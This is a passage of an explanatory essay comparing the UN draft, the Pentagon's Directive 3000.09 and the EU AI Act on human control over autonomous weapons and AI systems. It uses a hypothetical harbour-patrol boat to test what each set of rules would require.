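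The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and the ICRC renewed its call for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it would delay a ban on weapons that target people.

The Swiss view has some merit, but not much. The group previously had to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now it has to produce the instrument itself. But both mandates require consensus and leave the legal status open, so the countries that weakened the text in September can do so again. In the harbour case, the decision does not settle whether a human must review a target or how long a patrol may last.

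### "Appropriate levels" of judgement

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US delegation explained that "appropriate" was a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation.

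Like Article 14, this rule requires that human involvement be possible, but it doesn't require a person to decide on each attack. Judgement is required earlier, as senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. The people who authorise or operate one must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and weapons that only engage targets an operator has selected.

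The directive includes limits on time and area, but they depend on what the commander intends. Testing must show that the weapon can complete its engagements within the period and area that its commanders and operators intend. Together with the rule on breaking off or asking for input, this would cover a boat that strays outside the harbour or continues after its patrol should have ended. It would not prevent a patrol that is too long by design, because the duty officer intended it to last twelve hours. The UN draft goes further by telling states to impose limits, but unlike the directive, which a military must follow, it is not binding.

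Other provisions apply throughout a weapon's service. Operators must have displays they can readily understand, feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Changes to a weapon, including those that come from machine learning, can require new tests.

All this may soon be out of date because, according to 谭, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September. Several provisions of the 2023 text, including the reliance on human judgement, resemble those that American diplomats helped to remove in Geneva. That is a reason to watch the revision, but it doesn't show what the new text will contain.

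### What Trump and Xi said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

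The Chinese wording is broader because it covers AI in general, and "always" could describe a condition that lasts as long as a system runs. Bessent's version applies only to military decisions, and "involved" is a low standard, met even by a person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on. Neither statement specifies who must exercise control, over which actions or with what information, so neither can be assigned to a decision-point or a sustained-control account.

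In an earlier, more specific statement in November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't cover the warning systems a president would rely on to make that decision.

### What organisations have to supply

The table compares the three detailed sets of rules. The UN column describes the non-binding draft of December 2025, which countries later changed.

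| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | UN draft | US directive of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision on each action | Only for identifying people at a distance | No | No |
| Limits on time and area | No general rule | Yes, without figures | As the commander intends |
| A way to stop the system | Yes | Yes, or automatic shutdown | Yes |
| New checks after the system changes | If the change is substantial | If the effect is significant | Yes |
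| Over-reliance | Overseers can stay aware of it | Measures to reduce it | Training and clear displays |
| Proof that reviewers still catch mistakes | No | No | No |

The rules mostly cover the parts of sustained control that an inspector can find in a design or a document, such as a stop button, a time limit, a log or a test report. They do much less to ensure that people can still use these things after two years. An employer could satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act with a stop button that nobody has pressed since the system was installed. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent and trained. A court might read that as requiring refresher training, but the Act doesn't explicitly require employers to rehearse a shutdown or keep staff who can take over the work.

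The rules also don't require anyone to re-check an individual approval when the reasons for it change. The UN draft's time limits restrict how long an approval can stay out of date, and the AI Act's monitoring may reveal that a system has started to perform badly. The relief officer would not learn from either measure that the navy had reopened the water at noon, so the navy needs its own procedure for passing on that news.

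If the UN draft had bound the navy, its restriction of targets to military objects would have helped the fisherman most, because a fishing boat does not become a military object when its radio is silent. The patrol would have done better on the draft's other measures, since it had a closed area, a fixed period, a chain of command and a recall button, and an officer had considered the law that morning. The draft also calls for guidance, training and instructions for the people in charge, but it leaves the navy to decide whether that includes a briefing at 16:00.
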